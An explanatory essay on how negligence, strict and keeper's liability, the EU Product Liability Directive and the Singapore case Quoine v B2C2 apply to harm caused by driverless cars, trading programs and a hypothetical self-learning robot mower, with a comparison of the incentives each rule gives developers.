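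If a driverless car killed a pedestrian who was not using a crossing, the company would have to show what it had tested. It could not simply say that it had never learned how its cars respond to such pedestrians. The pedestrian would not have to foresee that an approaching car might be driverless or might fail to recognise someone in the road.

Rane compares this to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that can let a court infer carelessness when the defendant controlled whatever caused an accident. In the classic case, a barrel falls from a warehouse window. The injured passer-by cannot know how it fell, but the warehouse owner can investigate. Control therefore matters even in negligence, because the person who had it is usually best able to explain what happened.

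Rane suggests that companies might publish their cars' weaknesses to make accidents more foreseeable to others and so reduce their responsibility. That may be fair to a buyer who can choose another car, but it could be unfair to a pedestrian, who still has to cross the road after reading the warning. Publication should therefore count as evidence of careful testing, not as a way to shift blame.

### Liability for things under one's control

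Strict liability does not require the victim to prove that anyone was careless. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, the reasoning is that someone who is allowed to use a dangerous thing for their own purposes should also bear the loss if that danger causes harm.

The English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) established strict liability for dangerous things that escape. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he had not personally been careless. Later decisions narrowed the rule. The thing must escape from the defendant's land, and the victim cannot claim for personal injury, so the rule would not cover a driverless car that hits someone on a public road. The kind of damage an escape would cause must also have been foreseeable, even if the escape itself was not. English law applies a similar rule to dangerous animals,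 which does cover personal injury. A tiger's keeper must pay for the harm it does even if the cage was strong.

French law goes further and makes people liable for harm done by things in their keeping, even if the things are not especially dangerous. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. In 1941, France's highest civil court held that a doctor whose stolen car had killed a postman was no longer the car's keeper, because the thief had taken over its use, direction and control.

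The escape rule makes owners liable because they lost control, whereas the French rule may release them from liability if they lost it to another person. When a thief takes over a driverless car, which is a local loss of control in Scherer's terms, the French rule makes the thief liable. If nobody can control the car, there is no new keeper, and the owner would probably remain liable. French courts have also sometimes split the keeper's role, making the manufacturer liable for a thing's internal structure and the user liable for how it is handled. This could suit a machine whose owner chooses where it works but cannot change its software.

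### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Product liability falls between negligence and full strict liability. The victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends these rules to software. According to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024), the directive's preamble says that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers.

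As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new rules into national law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product and when the product left the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, or if it makes or agrees to changes to the product.

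Having control under the directive is different from being able to control what a machine does. A carmaker that can send its cars an update overnight has control in the directive's sense, even if it cannot stop a car that is about to drive into a flooded underpass.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within their control or from the lack of a safety update they could have supplied. A manufacturer that can still update a learning machine would therefore find it hard to argue that the machine was safe when sold and only later learned to behave dangerously. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

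Another defence also depends on foreseeability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This test is objective, so a manufacturer's own ignorance is not a defence. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of product if this serves the public interest.

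The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. A saver who lost only money through a program's bad trades would have to rely on other law, such as contract law.

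### *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal's contract case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020 SGCAI 2) raised the question of what a person must have foreseen when their program makes deals without them. The case concerned trades between computer programs on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange.

In April 2017, Quoine's own quoting program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. As existing orders ran out, few offers remained. The exchange's software then placed orders on behalf of some customers to buy the currency ether at the best available price. The best offers came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program had priced each ether at about 10 bitcoins, roughly 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set this price in advance for times when the program lacked enough market data.

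Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. Since no person at B2C2 had agreed to the trades as they happened, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports that the majority looked to the knowledge of Boonen, the programmer, because a program of this kind generally does only what its programmer has set it to do. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the program's offer,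 and whether he had acted to take advantage of this. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, but the appeal court also considered anything he learned later, before the trades took place.

Asia Law Network reports that Boonen did not have the necessary knowledge. The court thought the buyers had in any case been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contract. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Under that approach, a firm would gain less from leaving its program unwatched.

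Quoine had enough control over its exchange to undo the trades, but no right to do so, because its terms said a completed order was irreversible. A notice on its website said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this notice had never become part of the contract. The price was also not aberrant in the notice's sense, because both sides' orders had worked as intended.

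The majority's approach suits a deterministic program, one that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose knowledge should count when a program is not deterministic. But determinism is an imperfect dividing line, because a chess engine can be deterministic and still play moves that its programmer could not have foreseen. Boonen's knowledge was useful to the court because he had chosen the price of 10 bitcoins and could be asked why. With an investment program like Tyndaris's K1, a court might find no such human choice to examine.

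### A mower that learns

Suppose a hotel's robot mower works at night with nobody watching. Before selling it, the manufacturer tested it on dummies lying on grass, and it stopped every time. Over the summer, the hotel's gardeners keep leaving hoses on the lawn, and the mower learns that it can push past soft, narrow objects. In August it cuts the foot of a guest who has fallen asleep outside.

The guest first sues the manufacturer for negligence. If the judge asks whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that the mower would learn from hoses to ignore feet, the guest will probably lose. If the judge applies Abungu's categories, the guest can also argue that the manufacturer should have repeated its tests as the mower learned, or should have prevented the learning from changing the rule about stopping. The guest could still lose if the jury thought the original tests careful enough.

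Under a rule like the French one, the guest could instead sue the hotel, which decided where and when the mower worked. The guest would win without showing that anyone foresaw the danger. Under the EU directive, the guest would have a strong case against the manufacturer, because people are entitled to expect a mower not to cut someone lying still. If the manufacturer could send updates, it could not argue that the defect arose after the sale. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but engineers already know that learning can damage a machine's earlier skills.

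The table shows the likely verdicts when only one fact changes at a time. "Negligence" here means the test that depends on the details of how the accident happened.

| Facts | Negligence | Keeper's liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As described, and the manufacturer can send updates** | Nobody pays | The hotel pays | The manufacturer pays |
| **The manufacturer saw the problem in tests and sold the mower anyway** | The manufacturer pays | The hotel pays | The manufacturer pays |
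| **The manufacturer cannot send updates** | Nobody pays | The hotel pays | The manufacturer may escape by proving that the defect arose later |
| **A hacker steers the mower, after the hotel ignored warnings about its password** | The hacker pays, and probably the hotel | The hacker pays | The manufacturer pays if its security was defective |

In the first row, the guest receives compensation under the control-based rules but not under negligence. In the last row, negligence covers more than keeper's liability, because the hotel foresaw the danger even though it had lost control of the mower. If the guest had woken and moved away in time, nobody would owe compensation under any of these rules, because the out-of-control mower would not have hurt anyone.

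### What each rule encourages developers to do

In theory, a developer gains no protection from negligence liability by choosing not to investigate, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have known. In practice, not investigating can help the developer, because victims have to prove what an investigation would have found, and a developer that never tested has no damaging records.

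Suppose there is an even chance that a machine has a fault. A test that would reveal it costs £1 million, repairing it costs £2 million, and leaving it in place would cause injuries worth £10 million. A developer that tests and repairs any fault it finds expects to spend 1 + ½ × 2 = £2 million. A developer that does not test causes £5 million of harm on average. If every victim wins compensation, testing is cheaper for the developer. But if claims are so hard to prove that only a fifth of the harm is compensated, skipping the test costs the developer £1 million on average, half the expected cost of testing and repairing.

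A court that knew these figures should find the failure to test careless, because £2 million of precautions would have prevented £5 million of harm. But the developer has an incentive to test only if it expects to pay for more than 40 per cent of the harm. Rane's presumptions and the directive's rules on evidence would raise the share it expects to pay, and Abungu's proposal would too, by getting more cases to a jury.

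Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for faults, and no one has to prove what they should have known. But a manufacturer whose driverless car crashed half as often as human drivers would still have to pay for every remaining crash, and might withdraw the car even though that would make the roads more dangerous.

Rules based on control can also encourage people to give up control. Under the directive, a manufacturer loses a defence if it can update its mower, even though that ability would let it repair the mower. Courts can limit this incentive by treating a learning machine that nobody can correct as defective from the day it goes on sale.

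Scherer proposes to reward investigation more directly by having a government agency certify AI systems. The makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability. Developers would then have a reason to let outsiders examine their machines before anyone got hurt. But people could infer little from a certificate about a machine that kept learning afterwards, unless the agency examined it again.
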